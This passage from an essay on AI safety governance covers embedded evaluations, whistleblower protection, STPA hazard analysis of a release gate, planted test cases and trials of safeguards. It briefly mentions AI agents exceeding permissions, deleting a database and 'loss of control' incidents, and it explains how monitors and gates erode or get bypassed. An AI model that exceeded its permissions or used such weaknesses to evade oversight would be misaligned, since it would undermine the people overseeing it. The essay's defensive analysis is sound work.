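OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Some control by the company is reasonable, because an assessor could leak valuable secrets or details of a security flaw. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay would protect the public if attackers could exploit the problem.

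Compared with the trial in Gujarat, these agreements make the most progress on payment. Transluce has no fee to lose, but it hopes to do a larger assessment in 2027, which requires OpenAI's agreement. The companies still select their assessors, and the published terms include no check like the trial's second team, which repeated the auditors' measurements. Two assessors could provide a similar check by examining the same random sample of transcripts without seeing each other's conclusions.

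The right to explain what the company withheld is a useful protection for auditors, and one that Gujarat's factories did not offer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. It can stop readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a complete one, even though the missing evidence stays hidden.

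Narrow assignments can also make it unclear who is responsible. Each of OpenAI's four assessors examines a different part of its safety work, much as each coding agent had its own part of the sepsis program. Unless someone is responsible for what falls outside those assignments, employees and the public may assume that an assessor has checked something that none of them was allowed to see. The assessments had barely begun by the end of November 2026, so it is too early to know whether this will happen.

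### Punishing people who report problems

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and public evidence doesn't show who is right.

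The firings could discourage reporting even if justified, because other employees have to guess which conversations are safe. In Diekmann's model, that uncertainty raises c, the loss a person takes by speaking up. If that loss rises from one-fifth of the benefit to four-fifths, the chance that all ten people stay silent rises from 17% to 78%.

Aviation makes reporting safety problems less risky by protecting the people who do it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

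The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has therefore collected the reports since 1976, and it removes names before passing on what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still act on what it learns from other sources.

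Denmark's experience suggests that protecting people who report incidents can lead to far more reports. Its air traffic controllers filed about 15 a year before a 2001 law made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, and 980 in a year afterward. The law also penalized people for failing to report, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

Incident reports can jump without safety getting worse. Amy Edmondson (1996) found that hospital nursing teams with better leadership had more recorded medication errors, apparently because nurses felt able to admit them.

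An AI version of the aviation system would need someone to receive reports who cannot fire the employee and can keep technical secrets. It would also have to protect conversations with assessors. OpenAI's approved list makes those conversations harder to keep confidential. Companies face a similar problem with regulators and courts. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents involving a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Such a lawsuit can make companies more careful, but it can also make them less willing to disclose the next incident. The aviation system protects honest reports while still allowing punishment for accidents and deliberate wrongdoing.

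### Overseers who take the blame

Naming one responsible person prevents diffusion of responsibility only if that person can affect the outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who take the blame for an automated system they had little control over. She calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person's blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

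In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but did not recognize her as a pedestrian. The company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

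Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. But Uber had given her the job of watching a system that almost always works, which people are known to do badly, and had recently stopped putting a second person in the car. Blaming her alone would have left those decisions in place for the next driver.

When a developer approves an AI agent's command and it deletes a database, the log records the developer as the approver. If managers discipline the developer but keep sending as many approval requests with as little information, another loss is likely.

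## Testing a safety measure for side effects

Opponents of a reform often argue that it will have the opposite of its intended effect. The economist Albert Hirschman called this argument the *perversity thesis* and gave it a chapter in his 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. In an earlier lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), he traced the argument from the French Revolution to modern welfare policy. He concluded that reforms do backfire in this way, but much less often than people claim.

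One of his examples is the English Poor Laws. Critics said that relief encouraged idleness and so created more poverty. In 1834 Parliament made the workhouse the only form of help and made it harsh enough to deter people from asking for it. The new system separated families and provoked riots, and its evils came to look worse than the idleness it was supposed to prevent.

A manager who dislikes an approval gate can likewise make the clever-sounding argument that it will only make people careless, without offering any data.

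Hirschman accepted that measures have bad side effects but objected to the claim that these usually outweigh the benefit. He wrote that compulsory seat belts might make some drivers less alert but were unlikely to increase total deaths, and Cohen and Einav's later study supports him. One reason he gave for his view is that policymakers usually proceed in small, repeated steps, so they have a good chance of noticing and correcting a measure that backfires. This reasoning fits an alert that goes off every day, but it fits a safeguard against a once-in-50-years disaster less well because nobody gets enough experience to correct the mistake.

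### Why induced failures are easier to see

Accidents caused by a safety measure are usually reported, while those it prevents may leave nothing to record. Suppose a release gate stops nine models that would have done harm, but also delays an urgent repair, which lets an attacker in. Investigators will write up the attack. The nine models will look like cancelled products, and some employees will say the company was too cautious.

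Collections of backfires, such as Perrow's accidents or Hochstein's outages, can't show how often safety measures do more harm than good. Hirschman adds that people overlook welcome side effects because these create no problem to solve.

The bias can also run the other way. A team whose budget depends on the gate may count every blocked release as a disaster prevented, while the harm from a delay may fall in small amounts on many customers who never learn its cause. An organization has to look for both kinds of effect deliberately, and can start before adopting the measure.

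### Four questions about a release gate

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. She explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that older methods look mainly for parts that fail. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it can also find accidents in which every part works as designed. STPA therefore suits safety measures, which often do harm while working correctly, as the locked cockpit door did.

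Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. For every action a controller can take, they consider four ways it could lead to a hazard. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates these with an aircraft's automatic brakes, which can cause a hazard if they don't come on during landing, come on during takeoff, come on too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed down. The fourth applies only to actions that continue for some time.

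For a release gate at an AI laboratory, the loss might be harm to people outside the company. The hazard would be a model in use with safeguards too weak for its abilities. A committee controls the gate by placing a hold on a model and later lifting it, and it relies on test results, monitoring and customer reports. A hold lasts for a period, so all four questions apply:

| Question | What could happen | A change that would help |
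|---|---|---|
| Is the hold missing? | A team calls a much more capable model a minor update, so nobody reviews it. | Use capability tests, not the product's name, to decide what needs review. |
| Is it given when unsafe? | The committee holds a repair for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. | Create a fast route for repairs. |
| Is it given at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The hold begins after employees have given the model access to the company's code. | Start the hold before internal use. |
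| Does it stop too soon or last too long? | The committee lifts it before anyone has tested the monitor on the new model, or keeps it for months until teams look for a way around it. | Require a successful test alert, and set a deadline for the decision. |

The gate can cause failures by holding a repair or by never releasing a hold. Without the gate, the repair would have gone out and nobody would have needed a workaround. A missing or late hold mostly makes the gate weak. It causes a failure only if people relied on the gate and dropped a check they would otherwise have made.

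The last step is to ask why each of these might happen. The committee might hold the repair because it has test results for the new version but no information about the damage from the current one. It might understand the danger but meet only once a week. Or the report of the attacks might still be in someone's queue. A fast approval route for repairs would solve the second problem but not the third. It would also add a new action to analyse, because a team in a hurry could describe an ordinary release as a repair to use it.

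Analysts using STPA consider the worst case without estimating how likely it is. They can use it to list side effects to prevent or measure, but not to determine whether the gate is worth having. Leveson and Thomas say the four categories cover every way a control action can be unsafe, but analysts still have to think of the particular circumstances and can miss some.

### What STPA has found

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI laboratory reconstructed from public documents. Several responsibilities had no named owner, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a model. The documents named someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. If a release process has this gap, staff may lose time working out who can withdraw a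 model that turns out to be dangerous.

Laboratories may have assigned these duties without saying so publicly. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest many of the failure scenarios and did not establish that any of them had happened.

The evidence for STPA itself is encouraging but limited. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used STPA and two older methods to identify safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective and took the longest. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that experts from aviation regulators and NASA used it to find real flaws that independent teams had missed with existing methods. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so this was not an independent evaluation.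 Most of the experts also believed that STPA would have caught the problems with Boeing's 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they gave this opinion after two crashes had made the problems widely known.

Leveson herself writes that scientific evaluations of the new tools "are beginning". The two studies measured how well people found flaws, not how many accidents they prevented. Neither tested how well STPA finds the side effects of safety measures.

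### Planting test cases

The most direct way to test a measure already in use is to create a problem it should catch, as Anthropic did with its planted commands. An organization can also put a false entry in a safety document or stage a harmless event that should set off a monitor. The planted case must do no damage even if everyone misses it, and someone has to keep a list of these cases so that nobody later mistakes one for a real incident.

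A modest number of test cases is enough to find a serious weakness. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their detection rate is 80%, with an uncertainty range of about 67% to 89%. That range is too wide to distinguish a good reviewer from a slightly better one, but narrow enough to distinguish both from a reviewer who approves everything.

Planting cases also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the organization adds two planted ones per 1,000. Dangerous requests are now three times as common, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. The measured detection rate may be higher than the rate before planting began, and detection could fall again if the planting stops. Reviewers may also learn to tell planted cases from real ones, so whoever writes them should vary them and base some on real near misses.

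### A trial that looked for harm

An organization can use planted cases to test whether a measure catches what it should, but to find the measure's side effects, it needs to know what would have happened without it. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a hospital trial that shows how much this comparison can add.

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with a certain antibiotic are much more likely to bleed. In 2006, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that blocked orders for the two drugs together unless the clinician called the pharmacy or gave one particular reason. They randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned with a warning. Clinicians who got the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% in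 the other group.

The researchers also checked every month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed. They found four, including two whose treatment started three days late. The patients' records did not show an infection or blood clot caused by the delays, but the hospital's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical.

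If the researchers had counted only dropped orders, they would have reported that the alert was a great success. They still couldn't say whether it did more good than harm, because they had not established how much bleeding it prevented. Its effect began to weaken after the first three months, so a shorter trial would also have been misleading.

### Comparison groups inside one organization

An AI company can introduce a new release gate to a few teams at a time, in random order, and compare them with the teams still waiting. Every team eventually gets the gate, which makes the trial easier to justify. The comparison also makes a change that affects everyone, such as a new model, less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the gate. The Norwegian hospitals that tested the surgical checklist also introduced it in random order. No AI laboratory appears to have published a trial of this kind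 for a release gate.

An organization can test an alert by running it silently for a comparison group. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, software identified patients with kidney injury who were taking certain drugs. It warned the doctors of half of them and only logged the others. A company could test a new classifier in the same way, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The company would then learn how often the classifier would interrupt harmless work, and what happens when the actions it would have stopped go ahead. It should not let an action go ahead for this purpose if the action could cause a catastrophe.

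Both groups need the same measurements. These should include the harm the safety measure is meant to prevent, how often people bypass it, how long it delays urgent work and how many problems people report. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from an alert to an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and the amount of AI-written code compared with the time reviewers have to read it.

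These numbers are easy to misread on their own. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood-pressure advice for patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, often for good medical reasons, so counting overrides would have made the alert look worse than it was. Counting acceptances would have made it look better than it was, because doctors signed only about a third of the suggested orders they accepted. A fall in reports is also ambiguous, since it may mean that fewer things are going wrong or that people have become afraid to speak. An independent check of a random sample, like the repeated measurements in the Gujarat audit trial, can help show which.

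### Why a trial can't wait for a catastrophe

The outcome that matters most is usually too rare to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a trial needs roughly

Tasks in each group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the chance that a task goes wrong without the measure, and p₂ is the chance with it. Suppose that a new safeguard for AI agents halves three kinds of harm:

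| Outcome | Without the safeguard | With it | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds its permissions | 10% | 5% | 430 |
| Agent damages a live system | 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| Agent causes a catastrophe | 0.001% | 0.0005% | 4.7 million |

At 100,000 tasks a year in each group, the last trial would take 47 years. It would need about 47 catastrophes in the comparison group and 24 in the other before anyone could be confident that the safeguard worked. The shorter trials need about as many bad outcomes, but those happen more often and do less damage.

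A real trial would need more tasks, because tasks within a team tend to resemble each other. If a company assigns the safeguard by team, each team does 50 tasks, and 5% of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between teams, the first trial needs about 1,500 tasks in each group, or 30 teams. Many companies don't have 60 teams doing comparable work, so they would have to pool results with other companies or settle for detecting only large effects.

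A company therefore has to measure something more common than a catastrophe and explain how the two are connected. BP's reliance on its injury rate at Texas City shows how misleading a poor choice of measure can be. Leveson notes that the chemical industry commonly treats leaks as a warning sign, but that they would not have revealed the growing danger before its recent major accidents. She proposes identifying the assumptions that make a design safe and checking whether they still hold. A release gate might work only if reviewers have a full day for each model, models behave the same way in tests as in use, and the monitor has been tested with the current model. If one of these stops being true, the company has a reason to act even though nothing has gone wrong.

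This proposal is sensible, but no trial seems to have compared companies that track their assumptions with companies that don't.

### Owners and expiry dates

A measure that passes its trial can still become harmful later. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a laboratory might slowly lose several protections at once. Exceptions accumulate, the amount of AI-written code grows while the number of reviewers stays the same, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each decision makes sense to the person making it but reduces the margin of safety. A new model can also suddenly make a monitor obsolete.

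Each safety measure should have a named owner who can change it and receives the test results. The owner should recheck the measure after every major model upgrade. The owner also needs contact with the people who have to use the measure, because they are usually the first to know about a bypass.

An expiry date addresses the opposite problem, the build-up of safety clutter, by making a measure's owner show that it is still worth having. A minor form can lapse if nobody defends it. For a safeguard against a catastrophe, the date should trigger a review while the safeguard stays in force. Otherwise, it could lapse because a busy owner forgot a meeting.

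The organization should write down the grounds for removal when it introduces the measure, because people will find it harder to agree on a fair standard once the measure has defenders and opponents. For example, it might agree to redesign an approval prompt if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted cases, and to suspend the prompt if it delays two urgent repairs in a month. The Pennsylvania trial shows the value of watching for harm and being willing to stop, but it didn't test an expiry date or a permanent owner, so those recommendations rest on reasoning rather than evidence that they reduce accidents.

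### Records that let people recheck old tests

Evaluators sometimes discover a fault in a test environment months after using it. A 2026 opinion column in SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, argued that every AI evaluation should leave a record detailed enough to show whether such a fault affected it. The record would include the version of the test software, the targets, the model and its safeguards, the dates, the network rules actually in force, and where to find the remaining evidence. For the tests that Anthropic commissioned, a record stating only that the environment was isolated would have repeated that mistaken claim.

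The column also recommends that contracts require a testing company to notify every customer whose tests used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. That would suit a vendor such as Irregular, which has several competing customers.

Anthropic's search of its old transcripts is the best evidence that such records are useful. Anthropic at first overlooked one set of transcripts, which shows that a company needs to know what records it has as well as keep them. Detailed logs also carry a risk, because a thief could use them to learn how to attack the same systems.

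Records are worth testing before anyone relies on them to judge a measure. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of alerts about blood thinners. The researchers found that when a doctor corrected an order because of an alert, the system did not keep the original order, so it lost the evidence of the mistake whenever an alert worked. They fixed this before starting a larger trial.

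### When a quiet safeguard is still needed

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant had many layers of protection, but Leveson notes that poor maintenance and flawed design had undermined them, and that some, including refrigeration, had been turned off because of economic pressure. Refrigeration would have looked like an unnecessary expense on an ordinary day, but it was there to keep a dangerous chemical cold, which would have slowed the reaction that released the gas.

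A long quiet period is weak evidence that a safeguard against a rare event is useless. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to have disappeared or to still have a 2% chance of causing an incident each year. If it still exists, there is a 90% chance of seeing no incidents for five years. After five quiet years, the chance that it still exists has fallen only from 50% to about 47%. But if an alarm that should go off about once a month has been silent for a year, either the hazard has gone or the alarm is broken.

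A better approach is to use planted cases to test whether the safeguard would work if the event happened. For example, a company might face a 2% annual chance of a $100 million loss and have a safeguard that costs $300,000 a year, including the harm from its side effects. If the tests suggest that the safeguard would prevent half of such losses, it is worth $1 million a year and the company should keep it, even if it has never caught anything real. If they suggest that it would prevent only a tenth, it is worth $200,000 a year and the company should repair or replace it. The 2% is still a guess, and if the event could kill people outside the company, the $100 million has to include their losses too.

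Removing a measure can also cause accidents, so it should go through the same four questions and staged trial as introducing one. A company can turn off an alert for a few randomly chosen teams, keep logging it silently, and restore it if the log shows that those teams are missing something important. It should also remove only one measure at a time. If two independent safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, together they miss 1%. The owner of each can reasonably argue that the other provides enough protection, but if both are removed in the same month, the 99% of dangerous actions they would have stopped can go through.
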